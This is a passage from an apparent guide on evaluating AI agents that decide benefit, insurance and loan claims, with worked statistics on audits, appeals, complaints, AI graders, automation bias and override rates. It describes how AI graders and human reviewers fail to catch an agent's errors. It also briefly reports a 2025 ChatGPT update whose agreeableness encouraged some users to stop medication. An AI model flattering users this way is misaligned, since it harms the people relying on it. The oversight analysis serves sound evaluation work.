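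The complaint alleges that the tool has a "90% error rate", on the grounds that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Potter explains that the 90% applies only to the denials that patients challenged. If both figures were right, patients would appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18 of those appeals. The error rate across all denials would then be at least 0.18%, but we would not know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

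The two figures also come from different kinds of insurance. The complaint takes the 0.2% from KFF's data on Marketplace plans in 2021, not Medicare Advantage. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* explains that this series counts claims made after a patient has received care and leaves out prior authorisation. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the allegations and objects that the 90% appears to relate to the whole Medicare Advantage market, including other companies' plans.

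The inspector general's figures are better evidence for the plaintiffs. If the reversals were right, at least 17% of skilled nursing denials across the market were wrongful, which is serious even without the 90% claim. But this figure isn't specific to UnitedHealth or nH Predict, and it covers requests for admission, while much of the lawsuit is about ending care early.

The mix of approvals and denials provides another clue. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. As with the INSS in Brazil, the rise alone doesn't show that the extra denials were wrong.

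UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes decisions. A spokesperson for its Optum division called the tool "a guide" that helps providers and families plan a patient's care, according to Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. If that is right, nH Predict is not a decision agent, and the people who made the coverage decisions are responsible for any errors in them. The court has deferred that question.

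Patients must normally finish the official appeals process before they sue. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excused the plaintiffs from this requirement because further appeals would have been futile. Federal law blocked most of their claims, but two contract claims survive, which depend on whether UnitedHealth broke its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and how the company's AI Review Board oversees the tool, but not the source code.

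The court hasn't yet decided whether the case can proceed on behalf of all affected patients. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for this, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### When appeals fall for the wrong reason

A deployer can reduce appeals by making fewer mistakes or by making it harder to appeal. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* alleges that UnitedHealth made appeals harder. According to the plaintiffs, employees refused to give patients and doctors their nH Predict reports, calling the information proprietary. When patients won an appeal, the company allegedly asked immediately for updated medical records so that it could restart the process. UnitedHealth denies both allegations.

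The benefits agency could produce the same effect without meaning to. Suppose it shortens the deadline for appeals and adds four pages to the form:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 300 | 300 |
| Appeals | 200 | 80 |
| Reversals | 120 | 56 |
| Appeal rate | 10% | 4% |
| Overturn rate | 60% | 70% |
| Floor on the error rate | 6% | 2.8% |

A manager could report that reversals had fallen by more than half, even though the agent makes as many mistakes as before. The higher overturn rate may mean that only people with the strongest cases still appeal, but it could have other causes. Late appeals, half-finished forms and calls to the helpline would be better evidence that something is making it harder to appeal. If the audit sample shows the same error rate before and after, the agent hasn't improved.

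Automatic review makes the outcome depend less on the applicant's persistence. In Medicare Advantage, a patient who loses the first appeal automatically gets an independent review. KFF notes that patients in Medicaid managed care and Marketplace plans don't get one automatically. But the large majority of patients who are denied coverage never file a first appeal, so automatic review doesn't help them.

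### Making complaints usable

Complaints can cover problems that appeals leave out, such as a payment that arrived late or a letter in the wrong language. The deployer has to convert complaint counts into rates before comparing one month with another. If an agency receives 60 complaints about 10,000 decisions in one month and 90 about 18,000 in the next, the number of complaints rises by half but the rate falls from 6.0 to 5.0 per 1,000 decisions.

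The choice of denominator can greatly change a comparison. In 2024, UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of Medicare Advantage requests and Elevance denied 4.2%. But Elevance received 3.0 requests per enrollee and UnitedHealth received 1.0, so each company issued about 13 denials per 100 enrollees. Complaints per decision are usually the better measure for comparing agents, while complaints per person are better for measuring the burden on the public.

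A weighted score can hide one complaint about a missed rent payment and an eviction among 50 about a slow website. It is safer for staff to read every complaint of serious harm the day it arrives and to use statistics only for the rest.

Grouping complaints by cause can reveal a fault that no single case would. Suppose about three people a month normally complain that the agent ignored a payslip, and ten do so this month. If nothing had changed, ten or more such complaints would arrive by chance only about once in 900 months. The agency can then check its records of those ten decisions. If the same version of the model made all of them, or all ten payslips were photographs, the agency has a good idea of where to look for the fault.

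Many complaint systems handle complaints one by one and do little about patterns across them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank it is about, which has to respond. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no further enforcement or legislation resulting from the combined complaints, although researchers have found troubling patterns in them. By contrast, the US vaccine reporting system, VAERS, is used to look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine.

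Dai and colleagues propose something closer to VAERS for AI. Their method, *aggregated individual reporting*, has three parts:

1. People affected by one specific system report their own experiences of it.
2. An administrator combines the reports over time to assess how the system behaves.
3. Certain findings lead to action, such as a return to the previous version of a model.

The administrator of a complaints process can be the AI system's developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a charity. A developer can fix faults directly but may also ignore or conceal them. An outsider can bring legal or public pressure but sees little beyond the reports and may run out of money.

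In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so agreeable that it encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. Informal complaints spread online, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues think users were lucky, because the fault affected almost everyone and posts about it were popular. A benefits agent that misreads one type of pension statement would attract far less attention.

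### Allowing for people who do not report

Every reporting system misses people who don't know about it, don't have time or don't expect it to help. Dai and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this. The administrator can use the reports as they are, accepting that they are incomplete. It can make an explicit assumption about how much reporting differs between groups. Or it can gather other information, for instance by verifying some of the reports.

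Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, work out the mathematics of the second option. They compare a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who used the system. Suppose self-employed people make up 20% of the agency's applicants but 35% of those who report a wrongful denial. They are over-represented by a factor of 35/20, or 1.75. This could be because the agent wrongly denies them more often, because they complain more readily, or both:

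over-representation = relative risk × relative reporting

*Relative risk* is a group's rate of wrongful denials divided by the rate for all applicants. *Relative reporting* is the number of reports per wrongful denial in the group, divided by the same ratio for all applicants. Relative reporting includes mistaken reports, so a group that often complains about correct denials has a higher value.

The agency doesn't know the relative reporting, but it may be willing to assume a maximum. If self-employed people file at most 1.25 times as many reports per wrongful denial as applicants in general, their relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4, which means the agent wrongly denies them at least 40% more often than average. If they might file up to twice as many reports, the minimum falls to 0.875, and the complaints no longer show that the agent treats them worse.

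With stronger assumptions, the agency can estimate the error rate itself. Suppose it believes that 40% of wrongly denied applicants complain, along with 1% of everyone else, and that 3% of self-employed applicants complain. If *x* is the share of self-employed applicants whom the agent wrongly denies, then:

0.40*x* + 0.01(1 − *x*) = 0.03

This gives an *x* of about 5%. If only 20% of wrongly denied people complain, *x* is about 10.5%. The agency can't learn the share who complain from the complaints alone, but it could get a better estimate by auditing a random sample for wrongful denials and checking how many of those applicants had complained.

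The researchers designed their test to handle reports that arrive one by one and to correct for examining many groups. They tried it on mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, where earlier work had already identified the groups at greater risk. The test found those groups with a fraction of the data the earlier work had used. In the first months of Covid vaccination, doctors noticed cases of heart inflammation but not that young men accounted for most of the extra risk. Dai and colleagues argue that breaking the VAERS reports down by age and sex could have confirmed this sooner.

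The method detects harm much better in groups that complain than in groups that don't. Suppose the agent wrongly denies recent immigrants 1.75 times as often as other applicants, but they file only half as many reports per wrongful denial. They then file 0.875 times as many reports per applicant (1.75 × 0.5), so they appear to have fewer problems than average. Organised complaints can have the opposite effect and exaggerate a group's problems, as when crowds flood a product with bad reviews. The agency can reduce both distortions by printing a reporting link on every decision letter and auditing denials in groups that seldom complain.

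## Is the agent more accurate than the people it replaces?

An audit of denials gives the agency an error rate for the agent, but the agency needs the caseworkers' error rate to judge it. If the agent gets 15% of its denials wrong, that is an improvement if the caseworkers got 25% of theirs wrong, but a setback if they got 8% wrong. The comparison is fair only if the agency judges both by the same standard of correctness and properly samples the decisions of each.

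### What counts as the right answer

Deployers can judge a decision against four kinds of standard:

| Standard | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A later outcome | The borrower repays the loan | Slow, partly luck, and unknown for people who were refused |
| A rule with one correct application | The applicant earned enough last year to qualify | Depends on the facts in the file being true |
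| An expert panel | Three specialists decide whether a treatment is necessary | Expensive, and the experts may share a mistake |
| A second opinion | One doctor reads the file and agrees or disagrees | Measures agreement only |

The published results from Utah's prescription pilot rely on second opinions. Many decisions require more than one of these standards. An unemployment claim, for example, may depend both on past earnings, which anyone can add up, and on whether the applicant had a good reason to leave a job, which sensible people disagree about.

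Some files don't contain enough information for a decision. *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* tested six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on South Korea's reimbursement rules for gynaecological cancer drugs. Each of the 222 cases was eligible, ineligible or impossible to determine from the record. The models recognised 86.5–98.6% of the eligible and ineligible cases, but only 44.6–70.3% of the undeterminable ones. An agent should escalate undeterminable cases instead of guessing, and a test with only "approve" and "deny" as possible answers would not show when it had failed to do so.

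### Agreement is not accuracy

Suppose the agent and a caseworker independently decide the same 1,000 claims, and each approves 90% of them:

| | Caseworker approves | Caseworker denies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approves | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Agent denies | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

They agree on 910 claims, or 91%. That sounds high, but two people who approved 90% of claims at random would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved:

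kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A kappa of 0.5 is worrying here because, as the table shows, the caseworker would have approved 45 of the 100 people the agent denied.

Kappa also depends on the mix of decisions. If both had approved half the claims and still agreed on 91%, kappa would be 0.82. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) therefore warns against comparing kappas from samples with different mixes, and argues that no single threshold suits every decision. If two graders pass everything, their agreement is 100% and kappa is undefined.

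The agency can't tell from either figure who was right. If a caseworker is right on 90% of claims, a perfect agent would agree with them on only 90%. In *Street-Level AI* (2025), LLaMA and DeepSeek-R1, both now old models, ranked homeless households by their need for help. The rankings were poor predictors of which households received intensive services. But caseworkers' choices may have been wrong, or may have depended on which places were free, so the result doesn't establish that the models ranked households badly.

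The agency can find out whether the agent or the caseworker is more accurate by reviewing only the claims on which they disagree. If each claim has just two possible answers, one of them must be right in each of the 90 disputed claims. An expert panel decides those 90 without knowing who gave which answer. If it sides with the agent in 55 and the caseworker in 35, the agent made 20 fewer errors in 1,000 claims, so it is two percentage points more accurate. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 22. This method takes 90 panel decisions instead of 1,000, but it misses claims that both got wrong, so it can't provide an error rate for either.

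### Drawing an audit sample

To measure the agent's error rate, the agency needs to audit a random sample of the agent's decisions. If supervisors choose odd-looking files instead, they will find more errors than the agent typically makes. The agency should also sample approvals and denials separately, because a random sample of 400 decisions would include only about 89 denials.

The people who decide the cases again shouldn't see the agent's answer, since it might sway them. They should also judge human and AI decisions together, in random order. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) only partly followed this advice. Reviewers assessed the diagnoses of eight doctors and an AI system called Doctorina in one round. Four reviewers assessed four language models in a later round, and one of those reviewers handled 104 of the 150 cases. If that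 reviewer was unusually strict or lenient, the language models would look worse or better than the doctors even if their diagnoses were equally accurate.

The margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96 standard deviations, calculated as for a control chart:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p as the error rate and n as the sample size, the benefits agency's true error rates give:

| Cases in the sample | Denials (15% wrong) | Approvals (3% wrong) |
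|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 7.0 points | ± 3.3 points |
| 400 | ± 3.5 points | ± 1.7 points |
| 1,600 | ± 1.7 points | ± 0.8 points |

Quadrupling the number of audited files only halves the margin of error. Auditing 400 denials and 400 approvals each quarter would mean about 13 files per working day, which a few experienced caseworkers could manage.

As with the riskier drugs in Utah, the agency has to weight the two samples before combining them. Pooling them without weights would give about 72 errors in 800 cases, or 9%. Weighting the two error rates by the actual numbers of approvals and denials gives 5.7%, with a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points.

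Comparing two error rates takes many more cases than measuring one. Suppose 18% of caseworkers' denials are wrong, compared with 15% of the agent's. With 400 denials from each, the three-point difference has a margin of error of about five points, so the agency couldn't tell which was better. It would need about 2,400 from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It usually needs far fewer if the agent and the caseworkers decide the same claims.

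### Audits of unemployment benefits and food stamps

Two large US benefit programmes have run audits like this for decades. State unemployment offices draw random samples of paid and denied claims every week, and independent state investigators check them, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025). Each state audits 480 payments a year, or 360 in the ten smallest states. It also audits 450 denials, 150 each for too little past income, the reason for leaving the last job, and other grounds such as not looking for work.

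*Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) explains that the investigators conduct new interviews and collect new evidence, so they can discover that an employer never reported a worker's wages. They examine only the original ground for denial, so they know what the office decided and why. An audit of an AI agent could improve on this by having reviewers decide the claim before they see the agent's reasons.

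In the year to June 2025, states overpaid 12.65% of unemployment benefit money and underpaid 0.50%, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity*. O'Rourke found that 9–19% of denials over the past decade were improper. In 2023, 11.26% of denials based on past income were improper.

Audit samples can also show where errors are concentrated. In 7% of those denials over income, the state had recalculated the worker's wages before the audit but had not applied the alternative period that many states allow. That period usually counts more recent earnings. Investigators found 56% of these denials improper, compared with 6% of those where the state had not recalculated wages. The 7% accounted for more than a third of all improper denials over income. O'Rourke suggests that recalculations may be more common in difficult cases with incomplete wage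 records.

In California, mistakes in handling cases were far more common than wrong decisions. Auditors found errors in 97.45% of the state's income-based denials, but only 25.58% of the denials were improper. In most of the other denials with errors, the office had skipped a step that would not have changed the outcome. The California sample had 134 cases, so the 25.58% figure has a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points.

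The food-stamp programme, SNAP, has a similar system. eCFR's *§ 275.11 Sampling* requires each state to draw one sample of households that receive benefits and another of households it has refused or cut off. Under the standard formula, a state with 2,000 refusals and terminations a month must review at least 366 of them a year. The state may not replace a selected household with another. Otherwise, reviewers could swap hard-to-reach families for easier ones, whose cases may contain fewer errors. The samples leave out some groups, such as households under investigation for fraud, so the results don't apply to them.

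The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) put the payment error rate for SNAP, the federal food aid program, at 10.62% for fiscal year 2025, counting both overpayments and underpayments. States at or above 6% will have to pay 5–15% of the cost of benefits, in most cases as soon as October 2027, which gives them a reason to overlook mistakes in their own audits. Federal reviewers therefore recheck part of each state's sample, including at least 400 cases in the largest states that choose the smaller of two permitted sample sizes (eCFR). A company that audits its own agent has the same conflict of interest, and an outsider could likewise recheck part of its sample.

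The payment error rate covers only people who received benefits. For people whom states refused or cut off, a separate error rate was 44.5% in fiscal year 2023, according to FNS's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*. That rate includes late letters and unclear notices, but the decision itself was inaccurate in only 17% of cases.

None of these figures measures only how well officials apply the rules. If a claimant hides a new job, an agent that relies on the claimant's form will overpay, just as a caseworker would. So the agency has to audit its agent and its caseworkers to the same depth. If auditors phone employers to check the caseworkers' decisions but only reread the files for the agent's, they will find a smaller share of the agent's errors.

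### Outcomes that nobody sees

Lenders often compare an agent with their staff by looking at which loans defaulted. This comparison is subject to the *selective labels problem*, in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

Suppose a lender's staff approved 600 of 1,000 past applicants, and 36 of them (6%) defaulted. The lender now runs an agent on the same 1,000 applications. The agent also approves 600, but the staff had approved only 500 of those. Of those 500, 20 (4%) defaulted, so the agent seems better.

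The other 100 people never got a loan, so the lender's records can't show whether they would have repaid. The agent's default rate would be 3.3% if all of them had repaid and 20% if none had. Of the staff's remaining 100 borrowers, 16 defaulted, so the agent's default rate is lower than the staff's only if fewer than 16 of its own 100 would have defaulted.

A lender could find out whether the applicants it normally refuses would repay by making small loans to a random selection of them and accepting the losses as the cost of the information. If it assigns applications to staff at random, it can also see how people fare when a lenient loan officer approves them and a strict one would have refused. This method doesn't cover applicants whom every officer would refuse. In prescribing, approving risky cases at random would be indefensible, so experts have to review those cases instead.

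Benefits agencies are in a better position, because a person's entitlement doesn't depend on whether the agency paid the claim. An auditor can therefore investigate a refused claim as thoroughly as an approved one.

### Easy cases for the agent, hard ones for people

An agent that escalates difficult cases will usually look more accurate than the people who receive them. At the benefits agency, the full picture might be:

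| Claims | Agent's accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 that the agent settles | 94.3% | 96% |
| 1,000 that it escalates | 70% | 90% |

Caseworkers are more accurate on both kinds of claim here. The agency's records contain only the top-left and bottom-right figures, which make the agent look more than four points better. Comparing the agent with last year's caseworkers would also be unfair, because they handled every claim, including the hard ones.

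To get the missing 96%, the agency could send caseworkers a random 2% of the claims that the agent would settle (180 a month) without showing them the agent's answer. The missing 70% is easier to get, because the agency can have the agent decide escalated claims without acting on its answers.

### How consistent are people?

Human accuracy also depends on which humans the agency measures. In fiscal year 2024, the SNAP error rate for refusals, terminations and suspensions was 43.81% nationally, but it ranged from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). An agent with an error rate of 30% would look much less accurate than the staff in South Dakota but much more accurate than the staff in Georgia. Much of the gap between states may come from faulty notices and procedures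 rather than wrong decisions.

Judges can differ even when the question is narrow. Klerman and Spamann gave 61 US federal judges an invented car accident case and asked them to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Kansas capped damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, while Nebraska would allow the full $750,000. The judges had 50 minutes, both sides' arguments and the relevant legal texts. Posner and Saran (2026) later repeated the experiment with GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism*.

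The researchers used eight versions of the case, varying where the accident happened, which side was more sympathetic, and whether the judge sat in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a firm rule that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, under which courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers took this to mean the state where both people lived.

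Only 52% of the 61 judges reached the legally correct answer, about what random guessing between the two possible answers would produce. Sympathy didn't explain the errors, and Posner and Saran describe the rulings as seeming "rather random". The margin of error is about 12 points, but even 64% would be low for a question that lawyers would consider routine.

An inconsistent workforce is a weak baseline, and a consistent agent may treat people more equally. But it also repeats its mistakes across cases. If one caseworker in 20 misreads a kind of pension statement, the mistake will harm about 5% of the people who submit one, while the same mistake by the agent could harm all of them. The agent's mistake is easier to find and fix, provided someone is looking for it.

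### Recent comparisons with judges and claims experts

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both applied the correct state's law every time in Posner and Saran's experiment. Only older models without step-by-step reasoning did slightly worse than the judges. GPT-5 was more than a year old by late 2026, so newer models are unlikely to do poorly on this task.

It is less clear that the judges were wrong. Posner and Saran point out that South Dakota's standard gives judges discretion, and some may have used it to reach a result they thought fairer. They also discuss legal realism, a school of thought which holds that departing from the letter of the law can help the law develop. In *Judge AI* (2026), their earlier experiment with an appeal in a war crimes case, GPT and human judges agreed most of the time, but GPT followed precedent more strictly and behaved more like law students than like judges. Following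 rules strictly is a strength when an agent checks whether someone earned enough to qualify for a benefit, but it may be a mistake when the agent has to judge whether a person had "good cause" to quit.

Insurance claims produced the opposite result. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six models from 2026 on 3,780 car, property and health claims. GPT-5.6-sol wrote the claim files from real claim materials and insurance rules, and formulas set by experts determined the correct payouts. Four claims experts decided a sample of about a tenth of the claim families without seeing the answers:

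| Share correct | Six AI models | Claims experts |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to pay | 74.2–80.2% | 96.8% |
| Individual rules | Up to 95.5% | 94.0% |
| Every rule in a claim | Up to 36.9% | 92.5% |

The best model judged individual rules slightly more accurately than the experts did, but the experts were far better at deciding whether to pay a claim. The pattern of errors helps explain this. A claim involves about 23 rules on average. If a model gets each rule right 95.5% of the time and its errors are spread evenly, it will get all 23 right in only about 35% of claims (0.955^23), which is close to the actual result. The experts' errors were concentrated in a few claims, so most claims had none.

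Each claim also had variants that changed a fact but left unrelated evidence alone. When the change should have reversed a judgement about eligibility, cause or cover that a model had originally got right, the model failed to reverse it 29–40% of the time. All six models did worst on medical claims, making the right payout decision on 65–74% of them.

These results are a warning about health insurance in particular, but they aren't conclusive. The files were invented, and real ones may be messier for both people and models. Several of the models were lighter versions built for speed, and the test did not include the strongest models available at the end of 2026. An agent can also use software to check each rule and calculate the payout, whereas the models in the benchmark had to decide the payout without being given the individual rules. Together, the two studies suggest that current models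 can match or beat professionals at applying one clear rule to tidy facts, but that long chains of judgements are harder. A deployer still has to run the comparison on its own cases.

### Using a second AI model as the auditor

Expert reviewers are slow and expensive, so deployers may want a second AI model to grade the agent's decisions. A grader can read all 9,000 decisions a month instead of a few hundred. The agency needs to compare the grader's assessments with those of human reviewers before relying on it.

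In one encouraging test, *HealthAdminBench* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether an AI agent had completed steps in health care paperwork. On 60 randomly chosen steps, human reviewers agreed with each other 93.3% of the time and with GPT-5.4 equally often. Because the sample was small, the true rate of agreement between the humans could be anywhere from 84% to 98%.

Older models did worse. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models of the GPT-4.1 generation on the exam for members of Poland's procurement appeals board. Another model graded their answers, and its marks differed substantially from the human examiners' marks.

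High overall agreement can also hide weakness on the cases that matter most. The grader in *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) labelled whether chatbots recommended particular mental health treatments or advised against them. Where two human coders had given the same label, the grader matched it 95.5% of the time. But 87% of those labels were "recommended", so a program that always gave that answer would have matched 87% of them. On the rarer "advised against" label, the grader's score fell to 86.3%. A benefits agency has the same problem with wrongful approvals, because a grader that endorsed every approval would be right 97% of the time without catching any wrongful ones.

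Jarmak recommends testing graders on a sample with extra examples of rare errors, and on pairs of cases that differ by one important fault. Graders can favour longer answers, or answers from their own model family. A grader from a different company may reduce this second bias, but models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of AI grader, and its subtitle describes the newer kind as "Wrong in the Same Places".

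Shared mistakes can badly distort the estimated error rate. Suppose a grader catches 80% of wrongful denials in a general test and wrongly objects to 10% of correct ones. Among the agent's 2,000 denials, it would flag 240 of the 300 wrongful ones and 170 of the 1,700 correct ones, or 20.5% of the total. The agency can correct for the grader's known faults:

estimated error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.205 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 15%

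That is the true rate. Now suppose the grader misreads the same pension statements as the agent, so it catches only 40% of the agent's wrongful denials. It flags 120 wrongful denials and 170 correct ones, or 14.5% of the denials it grades. If the agency still assumes a detection rate of 80%, it will use the formula to estimate that 6.4% of denials are wrongful, which is less than half the true rate.

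The agency therefore has to measure the grader's detection rate on the agent's own mistakes, which only human auditors can identify. An audit of 400 denials would find about 60 wrongful ones. If the grader had caught only 24 of them, the agency would know the grader's detection rate was about 40%, give or take 12 points, rather than 80%.

Even an imperfect grader can help people find errors. Of the 410 denials that the better grader flags, 59% are wrongful, compared with 15% of all denials, so caseworkers who review the flagged files will correct far more mistakes per hour. About 60 wrongful denials would remain among the 1,590 files the grader passes, so the agency needs to keep auditing a random sample of the passed files, especially after either model changes.

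## Do human reviewers catch the agent's mistakes?

An AI grader can pick out suspicious files, but most deployers still want a person to decide whether to change the agent's decision. How much harm that person can prevent depends partly on when they see the file.

### Before, after or by sample

The benefits agency could have caseworkers check all 100 daily denials before the letters go out. Any mistakes they caught would harm nobody, but every applicant would wait longer. If a careful check takes 15 minutes, 100 denials take 25 hours, which is a full day's work for about four people.

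Caseworkers could instead check the same denials after the letters go out, as Utah planned for the second phase of its pilot. Applicants would hear sooner, but those the agent wrongly denied would go without money until a caseworker reached their file.

Checking a sample takes the least work, but a random 10% of each month's denials would include only about 30 of the 300 wrongful ones. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, recommends checking more of the cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

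### Automation bias

A reviewer who sees the agent's answer may simply accept it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. A caseworker might accept the agent's claim that an applicant earns too much, even though the payslip in the file shows otherwise. If the agent doesn't mention that a document is missing, the caseworker might not think to look for it.

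The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
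|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. These results may not apply to hospitals, because the AI was simulated and its suggestions were wrong unusually often.

The effect was smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. These changes corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38 new ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers put automation bias at 7% (38 of 560), but the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so when the AI was wrong, the experts must have given in more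 than 7% of the time. Time pressure didn't make them give in more often, but it made their mistakes larger.

The newest of these experiments used a language model. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with training in AI six written cases, along with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that they could choose whether to consult. The researchers had put serious errors in three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three language models from different families.

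The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval: 1.4 to 13.9). So warnings can help, but the benefit may be small. The traffic light also fails when the other models make the same mistake.

One trial in real clinics was more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers did little better than chance at telling from doctors' notes which consultations had used a chatbot. The doctors were apparently not copying the chatbot's assessments, but the result is weaker evidence about whether they would notice a mistake in one.

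Checking an agent is harder than checking a single suggestion because the mistake may be in any of its steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people who checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. They missed small but important errors in its log. A new display listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped reviewers find errors faster and made them more confident. It didn't make them meaningfully more accurate, so a deployer can't judge reviewers' accuracy by their confidence.

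Experienced users also take shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 software developers, some of whom treated passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. A caseworker reviewing an agent's decisions might likewise trust any denial that cites the right regulation.

### What the override rate can hide

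VioGén is a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. According to the EDPS, an external audit found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The system may have been right that often, or the officers may rarely have questioned it.

The override rate combines three unknowns. The *catch rate* is the share of the agent's errors that reviewers correct, and the *false-override rate* is the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly change:

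override rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false-override rate

Suppose the agency's caseworkers review all 2,000 monthly denials before they take effect and overturn 100 of them. Very different situations fit that figure:

| Situation | Agent's wrongful denials | Caught | Correct denials overturned | Override rate | Wrongful denials sent out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate agent, perfect reviewers | 100 (5%) | 100 | 0 | 5% | 0 |
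| Less accurate agent, reviewers catch a third | 300 (15%) | 100 | 0 | 5% | 200 |
| Less accurate agent, reviewers catch a fifth | 300 (15%) | 60 | 40 | 5% | 240 |

A change in the rate is just as ambiguous. If it falls from 5% to 3% after a model update, the agent may have improved, or its explanations may have become more persuasive.

Some regulators treat a very low override rate as a warning sign. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites European and British guidance under which a decision may count as fully automated if people agree with the system too often. This check can expose extreme rubber-stamping. But if the agency set its caseworkers a minimum override rate, they could meet it by reversing denials at random.

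### Planting known errors

The agency can measure the catch rate by mixing files with known errors into the caseworkers' queue. Security staff who X-ray bags already work with a similar system, Threat Image Projection. It inserts pictures of fictional threats at unpredictable times and immediately shows screeners whether they spotted each one.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends similar tests for people who oversee AI agents. The deployer can construct test cases with known answers, or have people decide past cases again with enough time. It then compares those answers with what reviewers catch under their normal workload.

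Suppose the caseworkers catch 20 of 50 planted errors. Their catch rate is 40%, and the formula for an audit sample gives the margin of error:

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6/50) = 0.14, or 14 percentage points

The true catch rate is therefore probably between 26% and 54%. The agency can use it to estimate the agent's error rate from the 5% override rate. If every override was right, the error rate is 5% ÷ 40%, or 12.5%, with a range of roughly 9% to 19%. At 12.5%, the agent makes about 250 wrongful denials a month, of which caseworkers catch 100 and the other 150 are sent out.

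If some overrides were wrong, this estimate is too high, so the agency should have experts check a sample of the overrides. If only 80 of the 100 overrides were right, the estimated error rate falls to 4% ÷ 40%, or 10%.

The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones. If the agency plants obvious mistakes, such as another person's payslip, caseworkers might catch 80% of them. The agency would then estimate an error rate of 6.25%, half the earlier figure. Errors from past audits make better test cases, but they leave out any kind of error the auditors also missed.

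Planting errors can also change how carefully people work. The EDPS notes that reviewers become less vigilant when errors are rare. If the agent made only 20 wrongful denials a month, 50 planted ones would more than triple the errors in the queue. The caseworkers might then be more alert than usual. That would help while the tests continue, but the measured catch rate would be higher than the rate in periods without tests.

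Reviewing 50 planted files at 15 minutes each takes 12.5 hours of caseworkers' time a month, plus the time to prepare the files. Halving the margin of error would take 200 files. The results are a poor measure of individual performance, because ten caseworkers would get only five planted errors each. Someone who normally catches 40% of errors would miss all five about 8% of the time.

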